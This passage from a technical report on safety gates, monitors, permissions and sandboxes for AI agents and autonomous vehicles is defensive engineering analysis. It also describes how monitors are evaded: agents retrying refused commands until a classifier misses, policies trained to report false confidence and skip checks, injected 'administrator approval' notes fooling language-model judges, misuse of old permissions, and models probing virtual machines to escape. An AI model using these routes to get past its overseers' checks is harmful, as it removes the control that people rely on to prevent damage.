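The gate in question tests each proposal separately. Suppose the coding agent's gate is a classifier that wrongly approves 5% of harmful commands, and that the agent may rewrite a refused command and submit it again. If the tests are independent and each wrongly approves a fraction $\alpha$, the probability that at least one of $k$ harmful commands gets through is

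$$1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

If a gate wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions and each try is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. Retrying raises the chance even if the agent isn't looking for a way round the gate. The same thing happens in a common setup where a language model writes several candidates and the software executes the first one that passes.

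The risk from retrying depends on how the classifier's errors on different rewrites are related. If it gives every rewrite the same verdict, 50 tries are no riskier than one. In the worst case its errors never coincide, and the probability that at least one of $k$ tries gets through is $k\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, that reaches 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. Engineers who haven't measured how the errors are related have to assume the worst case.

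In the running example, a refusal ends the session and a human programmer takes over, so the agent cannot try again. That protection disappears if someone configures the supervising software to restart failed tasks automatically, because each restart gives the agent another try.

A stricter threshold can limit the risk from retries, but the gate will then refuse more harmless commands. To keep the total risk at 5% over 50 tries, it may approve only 0.1% of harmful commands. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested 23 language-model judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful. With the threshold set to miss at most 10% of harmful instructions on a single decision, one of the better judges missed about 1% but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. With a 5% limit, every judge had to block everything. This second result reflects the sample size more than the quality of the judges,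 because Ray set each threshold using about half of the 35 harmful instructions, too few for the method to certify a 5% miss rate.

Misses add up even if the agent never retries. If 1% of an agent's commands are harmful and the gate independently misses 5% of those, the chance that at least one gets through in a session of 500 commands is $1-(1-0.01\times0.05)^{500}$, or about 22%.

### What the agent does after a refusal

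Ray also proves that recordings of an agent working without a gate are not always enough to predict how safe it will be with one. Two agents can behave identically when nothing blocks them, and the gate can have the same error rates on both, but after a refusal one agent may stop while the other proposes a new violation.

In one experiment, a small language-model agent was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Without a gate, attacks succeeded in 45 of 949 sessions. A strict gate cut this to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks succeed, a reduction that could be due to chance.

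Ray then compared the same 389 tasks with and without each gate. The lighter gate stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 22 succeeded only when it was on. A language model can respond differently to the same input between runs, so some of those 22 may also be due to chance. Even so, the two counts are close, which is a good reason to test a gate with the agent running behind it instead of scoring it on old logs.

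### Certifying a set of actions

Wan and colleagues propose that, before each decision, the gate compute a set of permitted actions and certify that every action in the set is viable, instead of testing proposals one at a time. A proposal in the set goes to the actuator, and any other proposal triggers the fallback. If the certificate is right, the set contains no harmful actions, so the policy cannot get one through by retrying.

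The yard vehicle's monitor already works this way. At 10 m/s with a gap of more than 16.51 metres, every acceleration the motor can deliver is viable, so the certified set contains them all. With a smaller gap, the set is empty and the vehicle brakes. For the coding agent, the set might contain every deletion whose full path is inside the disposable copy.

The preprint's separation theorem makes two claims of different strength. Both assume that the policy has no other route to an actuator.

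Certifying sets is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee on *admission* that holds for every policy. This is because the highest probability of executing a non-viable action, over all possible policies, equals the probability that the certified set contains one. A non-viable action can reach the actuator only if it is in the set. Conversely, if the set contains such an action, some policy will choose it, since the theorem covers policies with access to the true state of the world and to the set.

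The claim about *harm* runs in one direction only. If the gate certifies sets correctly and engineers have certified the fallback, then for every policy

$$P(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

- $\Gamma$ is the estimation risk, the probability that the true state is ever outside the range of states the gate considers possible.
- $\varepsilon_t$ is the admission risk at step $t$, the probability that the gate's calculation permits an action that is not viable in all of those states.
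- $\eta$ is the certificate risk, the probability that the fallback, or the analysis of which actions are viable, turns out to be wrong.

These conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, because a non-viable action doesn't always cause harm. For example, a vehicle that enters a doorway too fast to stop harms no one if nobody is there.

The admission term can easily dominate the bound. A vehicle that decides ten times a second makes 288,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift, so an admission risk of one in a billion per decision adds up to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ per shift. Wan and colleagues recommend making admission a fixed, deterministic calculation, such as comparing the stopping distance with the shortest gap consistent with the scanner readings. If engineers have shown that calculation to be correct, $\varepsilon_t$ is zero and the remaining statistical risk comes from estimating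 the state.

Certificate risk needs more careful treatment than the formula gives it. Wan and colleagues conclude that a poor policy reduces performance but not safety, because it only triggers the fallback more often. That is true if $\eta$ covers even a policy that triggers the fallback at every opportunity. For example, the fallback described earlier fails once in 10,000 demands, so taking the vehicle out of service after its twentieth emergency stop keeps the risk of a failed stop below 0.2% per shift, whatever the policy does. Without such a limit, the safety argument again depends on the policy's behaviour.

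### Routes around the gate

The warehouse vehicle fails the no-bypass condition because its steering commands reach the wheels unchecked. The speed limit near people can fix this without adding a gate, if the limit is low enough for every steering angle to be viable. For the coding agent, a password left accessible by mistake is a bypass if it opens a connection that the gate doesn't inspect. If there is a one in a hundred chance that the policy can reach an actuator directly, there is the same chance that nothing restricts what it does there.

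The theorem also covers only a single gate. If each of the agent's tools had its own gate, the proof would not apply without changes, because the gates on file reading and network access, for example, would each have incomplete information about what the agent had done.

Skipping the check when the policy reports high confidence is a less visible bypass. In the theorem's terms, the gate then certifies every possible action, so no bound below 1 on the probability of failure holds for all policies. A policy can learn to exploit this rule without intending to deceive. If training rewards finishing tasks quickly and the check causes delay, training will reinforce reports of high confidence whether or not they are accurate.

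Information from the policy is harmless if the gate uses it only to narrow the certified set. *Bounded Loops* (2026) gives a simple proof of a closely related rule for combining two checks. If an action needs approval from both, adding the second check cannot increase the number of harmful actions approved, however bad that check is, because each action must still pass the first. It may, however, lead to more harmless actions being refused. If approval from either check is enough, adding the second cannot increase refusals, but it may let through harmful actions that the first would have refused. The confidence rule is of this either-or type.

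Text can influence a language-model judge in a similar way even if nobody has written a waiver. Ray left the harmful instruction unchanged but added a short note, claiming an administrator's prior approval, to the text that 11 judges saw. At a fixed threshold, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the judges. A gate that compares file paths would not be affected, because it doesn't read explanations.

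### When a better policy leaves harder hazards

A monitor that misses some hazards cannot reliably certify sets of actions, so the accident rate depends on which hazards the policy creates. In the glare example, the camera monitor misses 60% of hazards in glare and 0.1% of other hazards, and half of the steering network's hazardous actions occur in glare.

Suppose retraining the network removes nine tenths of its hazardous actions in ordinary light. Its overall hazard rate drops by 45%, but the accident rate stays near 3 × 10⁻⁵ an hour because the monitor was already catching nearly all of the hazards that retraining removed. Coverage falls from 70% to 45%, although the monitor is unchanged. The table compares this with two other outcomes of retraining, with all rates in units of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

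| Steering network | Hazards in ordinary light | Hazards in glare | Accidents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 70% |
| Nine tenths of ordinary hazards removed | 0.5 | 5 | 3.0 | 45% |
| The same, but 40% more hazards in glare | 0.5 | 7 | 4.2 | 44% |
| Nine tenths of glare hazards removed | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 94% |

The networks in the second and fourth rows have the same overall hazard rate, but their accident rates differ by a factor of ten. Although the network in the third row is 25% safer than the original when each drives alone, the vehicle has 40% more accidents when it uses the new network. An engineer who measured only the new hazard rate and assumed the old coverage would expect accidents to fall in all three cases.

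Terrosi and colleagues found an instance of the third row in their driving simulator. They saved a neural-network controller at five stages of its training and ran each version on 2,400 simulated trips with the same laser-based monitor. In the lightest traffic, the controller's own crash rate fell from 0.95 per kilometre at the first stage to 0.29 at the fifth, while the monitor's coverage fell from 76% to 57%. With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version would have crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but crashed 18% more often with it. The monitored car was less safe with the fifth version than with the second at all four traffic levels. Multiplying the fifth version's hazard rate by the miss rate measured on the second would have underestimated its accidents by 39%.

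The monitor still prevented crashes for every version. The simulated car was far worse than any car a company could put on the road, and all five versions came from a single training run, so the experiment can't show how often such reversals happen. Terrosi and colleagues present it as proof that they can happen, which is enough to rule out a safety argument that depends on them not happening.

A recent experiment with a robot arm found the same fall in coverage but a better overall outcome. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm that places a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged from a low front camera whether the arm had succeeded. The researchers trained the arm only on successes the simulator had confirmed, so training did not reward fooling the judge. The arm's success rate rose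 from 66.8% to 97.0%. Failures in which the gripper was still holding the cube above the tray floor fell from 15.9% of attempts to 1.8%, but the share of these that the judge accepted as successes rose from 31.1% to 50.0%.

The tray's rim seems to be the cause. The camera can see the gap beneath the cube when the cube hangs above the rim, but the rim hides the gap when the cube is below it. In a separate test, the judge accepted none of 160 failures above the rim and 148 of 160 below it. Training had increased the share of remaining failures that were below the rim.

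The experiment used a scripted controller with a few adjustable settings, which may have helped produce the effect. Refitting those settings to all attempts, good and bad, raised the judge's miss rate to 41.4%, so about half of the increase did not come from learning from successes.

In both experiments, the share of hazards that the monitor missed rose by a factor of about 1.6. For the robot arm, failures fell by a factor of nine, so undetected failures per attempt still fell from 5.0% to 0.9%. For the car in heavier traffic, hazards fell by only a quarter, so accidents rose. Retraining makes the whole system safer only if the hazard rate falls by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. Developers therefore have to report the hazard rate, the miss rate and their product, the accident rate, for each new policy.

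### Policies trained behind a monitor

A policy trained with a monitor may come to rely on it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies in different ways and tested them with runtime assurance switched on and off. In one task, a simulated spacecraft had to dock gently with another while a monitor enforced a speed limit that dropped as the spacecraft got closer.

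| Task and training | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum, monitor in training | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions, monitor in training | 92% | 34% |
| The same, with a penalty for each intervention | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions, with the penalty | 89% | 92% |

Dependence on the monitor varied with the random seed, even between policies trained in the same way. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely but did not prevent it. Developers can't tell from the training method whether a particular policy depends on its monitor, so they have to test it in simulation with the monitor off.

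*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports a larger effect on a simulated drone. A policy trained behind a safety filter scored 214 out of 250 with the filter on and 31 with it off. A policy trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 200 with the filter on and 222 with it off. With a stronger penalty for corrections, the filter-trained policy scored about 211 with or without the filter. However, every policy broke the safety limits without a filter, partly because the course extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so following it closely meant crossing the boundary.

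Depending on the filter is acceptable if it always stays on, and training with it has clear advantages. The drone policies trained behind a filter broke the limits on about 0.2% of training steps, compared with at least 67% for those trained without one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that such training need not reduce final performance. If the filter prevents every violation and interferes no more than necessary, and the same filter stays in place after training, a suitable learning algorithm still reaches the best policy that the safety constraint allows. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the monitor and its penalty together let a simulated drone stray about three times as far by one measure.

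However, these results assume a filter that catches everything. If the monitor is the warehouse camera and training penalizes interventions, the network is penalized for 99.9% of its hazardous actions in ordinary light but only 40% of those in glare. Training then discourages the hazards the camera already stops more strongly than the ones it misses, which could produce the second row of the glare table. Terrosi and colleagues name this as a question for further research, and it seems a good reason to keep at least one monitor out of training. If the camera supplies the penalties, developers can use the laser scanner to find out which hazards remain.

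### Which changes need new evidence

Wan and colleagues would require no new safety argument for a new policy as long as the state estimate, the admission calculation and the fallback are untouched. Terrosi and colleagues call for a joint assessment of the whole architecture every time the learned component changes. The two rules are compatible because they apply to different kinds of protection:

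| Change | If the gate certifies sets of actions | If the monitor only has a measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain or replace the policy | No new safety evidence; measure task success and how often the fallback acts | Hazard rate and coverage, both measured on the new policy |
| Let the policy retry or offer several candidates | None | Chance that a harmful action gets through in a whole session |
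| Add a tool, credential or network connection | Whether every route passes the gate; which uses are viable | The same, plus coverage of the new hazards |
| Change a sensor or the operating domain | Estimation risk, and whether the certificates still apply | Hazard rate and coverage in each condition |
| Change the gate's rule or threshold | Admission risk; task success of any policy trained behind the old gate | Coverage, false alarms and what the policy does after a refusal |
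| Change the brake, the load or the fallback | Viable actions and certificate risk | The same, plus whether interventions still come in time |

The middle column applies only if the theorem's conditions hold, including a certificate that covers the most frequent use of the fallback. A system can need both the middle and right columns. For the coding agent, the sandbox and path checks belong in the middle column, and a classifier that looks for suspicious commands belongs in the right one. Developers can settle these requirements before the first release, which is also the idea behind the change-control plans that some regulators accept.

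Developers may not be able to collect enough hazardous actions to remeasure coverage for every monthly update. A less demanding check is to compare the old and new policies condition by condition. If the hazard rate has not risen in any condition, and the monitor still misses the same share of hazardous actions in each one, the accident rate cannot have risen. The network with more hazards in glare would fail this check, even though its overall hazard rate had fallen.

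The weak point is the list of conditions. In the tray experiment, "still holding the cube" looks like a single condition. Failures of that kind became much rarer, and applying the original 31.1% miss rate to them would have predicted undetected failures in about 0.5% of attempts, but the actual figure was 0.9%. Guan and colleagues recommend keeping test cases close to the boundary between success and failure. Here, the developers would have learned from such cases to count failures above and below the rim separately.

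## What must be shown about the actuators?

The yard vehicle's monitor switches to the fallback at a distance that engineers calculated from three hardware figures: the motor accelerates the vehicle at no more than 2 m/s², the brake engages within 0.5 seconds, and it then slows the vehicle at 5 m/s² or more. The Simplex guarantee holds only while all three figures are correct, so brake wear can invalidate it even if nobody retrains the policy.

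Engineers need an upper limit on what the policy's actuators can do and a lower limit on what the fallback's actuators can do, so a stronger motor weakens the safety argument, while a stronger brake helps it. Similarly, in software, the coding agent's credentials should give it access to as little as possible, but the supervising software must always be able to end the session.

| Property | Yard vehicle | Coding agent |
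|---|---|---|
| Authority | Least braking and greatest acceleration available | Files, accounts and money that a credential can reach |
| Rate | How fast braking force builds up | Records deleted or euros spent per minute |
| Delay | Time from brake command to braking | Time from withdrawing a credential to the last request it still opens |
| Accuracy | Whether half braking gives half the deceleration | Whether a command changes only the files it names |
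| Failure behaviour | What the brake does when the power fails | Whether a request that timed out took effect |
| Safe state | Standstill, if stopping there harms nobody | Session over, disposable copy deleted |

The rate at which an actuator's output can change is easy to overlook. In the stopping formula, the brake does nothing for half a second and then applies fully. If the deceleration instead builds up by 5 m/s² each second, the vehicle reaches full braking a second later and travels about 4.9 metres further.

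How much accuracy matters depends on the method. Simplex only commands full braking, so a guaranteed minimum deceleration is enough. A barrier filter may command 2.5 m/s² and get 2.2. It will command more at the next step, but if the brake is also weak at full strength, the filter eventually reaches full braking and can't correct the remaining shortfall.

How an actuator fails is mostly a design choice. In a spring-applied brake, springs press the pads on and electrical power holds them off, so a power cut stops the vehicle. A brake that needs power to engage can't serve as a fallback during a power cut.

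### A brake at half strength

Worn pads can halve the yard vehicle's braking just as a wet surface can, and with the same result: the vehicle needs about 26.9 metres to stop, its monitor still switches at 16.5, and it strikes the obstacle at about 7.2 m/s. In the worst case, the brake takes hold at 10.2 m/s with exactly the room left that the assumed braking $a$ requires. If the real braking is $a'$, the impact speed is

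$$v_{\text{impact}} = 10.2\,\sqrt{1 - a'/a}$$

| Real braking | Distance needed | Impact speed if the monitor switches at 16.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 16.5 m | none |
| 4.5 m/s² | 17.7 m | 3.2 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 19.1 m | 4.6 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 26.9 m | 7.2 m/s |

Because of the square root, a small loss of braking strength causes a disproportionately high impact speed. A brake that has lost a tenth of its strength lets the vehicle hit the obstacle at almost a third of its initial speed. Delay has a similar effect. If an otherwise perfect brake takes hold 0.3 seconds late, the impact speed is 5.5 m/s.

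Engineers can add a margin for wear, but they can't know at design time how worn a particular brake will be later, so the braking figure needs its own check in operation. The obvious check is to compare commanded with measured deceleration every time the vehicle slows down. This will catch a brake that responds late or weakly to ordinary commands, but gentle stops reveal little about maximum braking, because a brake that delivers 1 m/s² reliably can still fail to reach 5 m/s².

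A better check is a full stop on a clear strip before each shift. If the vehicle decelerates at only 2.5 m/s², the monitor can switch at 26.9 metres instead, or the motor controller can cap the speed at 7.5 m/s, at which the old switching distance is still long enough. Either change restores the proof without taking the vehicle out of service. However, a test on a dry strip would not reveal an oil patch elsewhere in the yard. A second brake would not help on the oil either, because the tyres would still slip. The remaining options are to exclude such surfaces from the operating domain or to assume the worst surface that the vehicle might meet.

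### Tempe, 2018: braking that the operator was supposed to supply

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, had working brakes. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the driving software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

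After that second, Uber's design let the software brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could increase at 5 m/s² per second. The software calculated that braking within those limits could not avoid the pedestrian, so it sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator started to steer, 0.02 seconds before it struck the pedestrian.

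Removing the one-second wait would have achieved little by itself. The recorded speeds put the car roughly 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Within Uber's limits, the braking would still have been building up when the car got there, and the impact speed would have been somewhere between 31 and 35 mph. The police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², on that road. At that rate it would have stopped in just under 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly, or hit her at about 15 mph if they had taken 0.2 seconds. (These are rough calculations, and they ignore her own movement.)

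The car, a Volvo, also had its manufacturer's emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for which command should take priority if both systems tried to brake. The missing rule is an actuator problem, since any brake with two controllers needs one. For an emergency brake, the simplest rule is to apply the harder braking command.

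Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. In 17 of them, its system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

The design wrongly relied on the operator to supply the braking that the automation withheld. Suppressing false alarms and switching off a second system that might interfere are defensible if an alert person has a foot over the pedal. But the operator had spent 34% of the moving part of the trip looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and looked back at the road about one second before impact. Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked how the remaining one behaved. Three other decisions therefore relied on a fallback that was in effect an actuator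 with an unknown delay.

Uber afterwards removed the suppression period and let the software brake to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in hard braking from false emergencies. The original worry may have been exaggerated, but Uber had also improved the rest of the software by then.

### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that caused harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Almost immediately it moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024) includes a root-cause analysis of the accident by the consultancy Exponent.

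Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. The dragging, however, resulted from the software's response to the impact. After a collision, the software chose between an emergency stop and the less drastic manoeuvre of stopping in the outermost lane, based partly on where the car had been hit. Just before this collision, the laser sensors used to locate the impact had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. It therefore treated a frontal collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but a labelling error in its map prevented the software from recognising this.

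The steering, motor and brakes all did as the software commanded, but the assumption that pulling over leads to a safe state failed. It is true only if nobody is under or against the car. The software needed accurate tracking to establish that, and it had lost track of the pedestrian just before impact. The fallback therefore depended on the same information whose failure had made it necessary, which is another instance of the common-cause problem.

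A check on its wheels finally stopped the taxi. About 5.8 seconds after the impact, the left rear wheel's rotation differed enough from the other wheels' that the software declared a fault and ordered an immediate stop. The taxi came to rest three seconds later. Nobody had designed this check to detect a person under the car, but it is a decent argument for monitoring actuators directly, because the wheels gave evidence that the perception system had missed.

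Cruise ranked faults by how much driving ability remained. A car with a moderate fault would pull over to a safe place, and only a car that had completely lost its main driving system would stop quickly in its lane. That order makes sense for a car that breaks down in traffic, where a stationary taxi can block a fire engine, but much less sense after a collision. Stopping in lane requires little more than a brake, whereas pulling over also requires the motor, the steering, the map and a correct picture of the surroundings. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. A sensible rule would keep the car where it is after any contact until a person has checked around and beneath it, as the construction forklift waits for an operator.

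### Limiting what tools and credentials can do

Engineers should first establish what the coding agent has the authority to do. A tool's description is poor evidence of this, because a tool called "read file" can read the whole company's files if it runs under an administrator's account. Engineers should list what each credential permits, then try the forbidden actions with it and check that every one is refused. This is the software version of the full stop before a shift. A narrow permission might let the agent read one table of a database or submit changes to one branch of a project.

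Rate limits bound the damage an agent can do before anyone responds. If a credential permits $r$ harmful effects an hour and stopping the agent takes $t$ hours, the damage is at most about $rt$. Suppose the response takes 90 minutes, as in the slowest sequence of OpenAI's stages. An agent that can delete 1,000 records a second could delete 5.4 million in that time, but only about 15 if the database accepts ten deletions an hour.

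The limit has to count effects rather than commands, because a single command can delete an entire table. It should also apply to the whole account rather than to each session, or ten copies of the agent would have ten allowances. Spending limits work the same way, and the bank or cloud provider should enforce them, because a budget doesn't constrain an agent that can edit it.

Staging makes an action reversible for a while. A deleted file can spend a week in a recovery folder, an outgoing email can wait for half an hour, and a software update can go to 1% of machines first. The waiting period must be longer than people need to notice a problem and act on it, so half an hour is too short if that takes 90 minutes. The agent must also not have permission to empty the recovery folder or release the email early.

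How actuators fail also matters. For example, if a payment request times out, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and it may pay twice if it tries again. A common remedy is to give each payment a unique number and have the bank ignore requests that repeat a number.

### Authority that expires

An agent may need a permission for only one step of a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what happens when a coding agent keeps the permission after that step, and proposes PORTICO, a gate that revokes it.

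In the main example, an agent must add a timeout setting to one source file and carry it through to a second. Before the task starts, people write a contract that lists which files the agent may use at the start, which it may request later, which it may never touch, and which events end each temporary permission. The agent begins with access to the first file and its test. When it requests the second file, PORTICO checks the request against the contract and issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and those operations. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and refuses any later attempt to use it.

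The agent can't prolong a permission by claiming that its work is unfinished. Only events outside the agent's control count, such as a person's approval or the result of a test that PORTICO itself launched.

To isolate the effect of cancelling permissions, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that started with the same permissions and granted the same extra ones at the same moments, but never cancelled any.

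| Test | PORTICO | Same grants, never withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Rereading a file allowed after its permission should have ended | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forbidden write carried out with an old handle, scripted | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Forbidden effect carried out with an old handle, live model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

For the last row, the language model Qwen3-Coder 30B used a handle once for its proper purpose and then received a malicious instruction to use it again. The six cases covered file writes, changes to version-control data and network connections.

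The perfect split in these results mainly confirms that PORTICO works as designed, since a system that never withdraws permissions will accept old ones. Santos-Grueiro calls the scripted writes a conformance check and says that the live cases do not estimate how often attacks would succeed. In the broader tests, the same contract controlled the agent and determined what counted as a violation. If the contract had wrongly permitted a file, the agent's use of that file would not have counted as a violation.

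### What expiry costs in finished work

Santos-Grueiro ran 37 coding tasks five times each, many of which needed access beyond the starting permissions. Agents behind PORTICO completed 161 of the 185 runs (87%), and agents with a fixed list of permitted tools and paths completed 180 (97%). A version of PORTICO that kept the narrow starting permissions but allowed no requests completed only 21%, so most of the potential loss comes from the narrow permissions, and temporary grants recover most of it. The remaining gap partly overstates PORTICO's disadvantage, because only 92% of runs with the fixed list stayed within the contract, while all of PORTICO's did.

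Results were less favourable in a supplementary test on real software projects, where agents completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a permission too early, some had no way to renew one, and some agents did not ask again. In the main test on real projects, every system completed all 14 tasks, so the effect on task completion evidently varies with the contract and the model.

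Whether the extra human work PORTICO requires is worthwhile depends on how much damage an old permission could do. Suppose PORTICO sends ten more tasks in every hundred to a human programmer, as in the first comparison, and each takes an hour. If a serious incident takes 1,000 hours to repair, PORTICO saves as much work as it adds by preventing one such incident in every 10,000 tasks. The experiments don't show whether it would, because they didn't measure how often agents misuse old permissions without prompting.

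Designers don't have to treat all permissions alike, though. Withdrawing access to a file that the agent has already read protects little, because the contents may still be in the model's context. It makes more sense to leave some tasks unfinished in order to withdraw permissions to write, send data out or use a live password.

How much expiring permissions reduce task performance may also depend on how they expire. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes short programs in Scala instead of calling tools directly. A program can open a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any program that tries to keep access after the block ends, before it runs. The paper reports no significant loss in task performance. This result is not directly comparable with PORTICO's figures, because the tasks differ and a permission here ends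 with a block of code rather than an event such as a passed test. But the loss could plausibly be smaller with this approach because the agent decides where the block ends and can rewrite a program that the compiler rejects.

PORTICO, which checks permissions while the agent works, must also account for delay. If a permission ends while a command is running, cancelling the handle does not stop the command. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee therefore requires the gate to check each handle immediately before the command takes effect, or to finish one command before processing the next event. Like the guarantee for certified sets of actions, it covers only commands that go through the gate.

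## What must be shown about the sandbox?

The sandbox has to contain any command that the coding agent's gate lets through by mistake, so engineers have to show that no command the agent writes can affect anything outside the disposable copy.

*Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes a more traditional use of sandboxes, in which people run games from unknown developers or software from dubious websites with little risk to the rest of the computer. Such a program does what its author wrote, whereas a coding agent can read an error message and write a new program to get around whatever caused it. The agent may therefore find weaknesses that ordinary software would never encounter.

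### Three requirements from 1972

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that controls access to a computer's resources. It must check every access, and the programs it controls must be unable to alter it. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can be sure that it meets the other two requirements. The requirement to check every access is an early form of the no-bypass condition.

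Sandboxes usually combine three kinds of boundary. The innermost is operating-system isolation. The processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, so to use the disk or network they must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can deny access. The second is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the real computer. The third is a network boundary, such as a firewall on a separate machine, which limits the other computers that the real computer and everything running on it can contact.

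| Boundary | Does it check every access? | Can the agent alter it? | Is it small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system isolation | Yes, if the rules cover every kind of resource | Only through a flaw in the kernel, which the agent shares with other programs | No; the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code |
| Virtual machine | Yes, except for folders and services that people share with it | Only through a flaw in the hypervisor or the simulated devices | Sometimes, but simulated devices add a lot of code |
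| Network boundary | Only if no other route leads out | Only by breaking into another machine | The rules may be short, but the software that applies them often isn't |

Ordinary sandboxes fall furthest short in the last column, so engineers stack the boundaries. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after July 2026 with all three, and the outermost cuts the cluster of computers off from the internet. An agent that finds a flaw in the kernel is then still inside a virtual machine. But the layers provide separate protection only if they fail independently, and an administrator password shared by all three would open them all.

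### What a verified kernel proves

One kernel does meet the third requirement. seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it handles only memory, processor time and messages between programs, and leaves everything else to software outside it. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof about its roughly 8,700 lines of C code. In outline, they proved that

$$\text{behaviours(code)} \subseteq \text{behaviours(specification)}$$

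The kernel's code can do only what its specification permits. For example, if the specification never lets a program write to memory without permission, the code never does either. A proof-checking program verified each step of the proof, so nobody has to rely on a person to check its roughly 200,000 lines. Later work extended the result, for certain processors, to the compiled program that the machine runs. It also showed that programs can change only what their permissions allow and cannot use the kernel to read one another's data.

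These results hold for every program that could run on the kernel, much as the Simplex proof holds for every policy. A more capable agent can't get round the proof by being clever, but it can look for places where the proof's assumptions are false:

- The processor and memory behave as the proof's model of them describes.
- The start-up code and a small amount of hand-written machine-level code are correct.
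- Devices such as network cards cannot write to memory without the kernel's control.
- Whoever set up the system gave each program the right permissions.

The proof of confidentiality also leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

For the coding agent, the assumption about permissions is probably the easiest to get wrong. If an administrator mistakenly gives the sandbox write access to a shared drive, a correctly working kernel will still allow the agent to write to it.

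The agent also needs compilers and package managers, which need an operating system like Linux. Engineers can run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. The proof then helps show that the virtual machine is isolated from whatever else runs on seL4, but it doesn't cover anything inside the machine or the software that connects it to the network. This still suits the coding agent well, because everything inside its virtual machine is disposable.

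### A claim that names the model and expires

Most sandboxes have no such proof. The evidence for them is that people or models have tried to get out and failed, and its value depends on who tried. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports on an experimenter who tried to contain GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model with strong hacking skills, in a virtual machine. The experimenter concluded that an off-the-shelf machine exposes too much code for an agent to probe, and that even a feature as innocuous as a display adds more. One test doesn't show that every virtual machine is inadequate, and one with most of its features removed might have contained the model. But a sandbox that would contain a weak model for years can be inadequate for a stronger one.

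A useful claim about a sandbox therefore states what the sandbox was tested against. For the coding agent, it might read: "In 500 runs of this model version, with its four tools, two days per run and up to ten copies working together, nothing outside a sandbox with this configuration changed." The claim expires when someone changes the model, its tools, its time limit or the configuration, or when anyone publishes a flaw in the software that enforces the boundary, even if nothing at the company has changed.

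The earlier result that a new policy needs no new safety evidence assumes that the policy cannot bypass the gate. If the only evidence for this is that an earlier model tried and failed, the assumption has to be checked again when the model is replaced.

OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. In September 2026 it published guidelines recommending a similar practice to other developers. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should first analyse whether the test itself is safe, then attack their own sandboxes with checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in training). They should also attack every service the model could access.

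This is the right kind of attacker, but the model keeps learning after the checkpoint, so the version inside the sandbox next week may be more capable than the one that failed to escape. Developers can build in a margin by giving the testers advantages that the deployed model lacks, such as the sandbox's source code, more time, or a starting point where one layer has already failed. If a model with full control of the virtual machine still cannot leave it, the claim can remain true even if the model becomes somewhat more capable.

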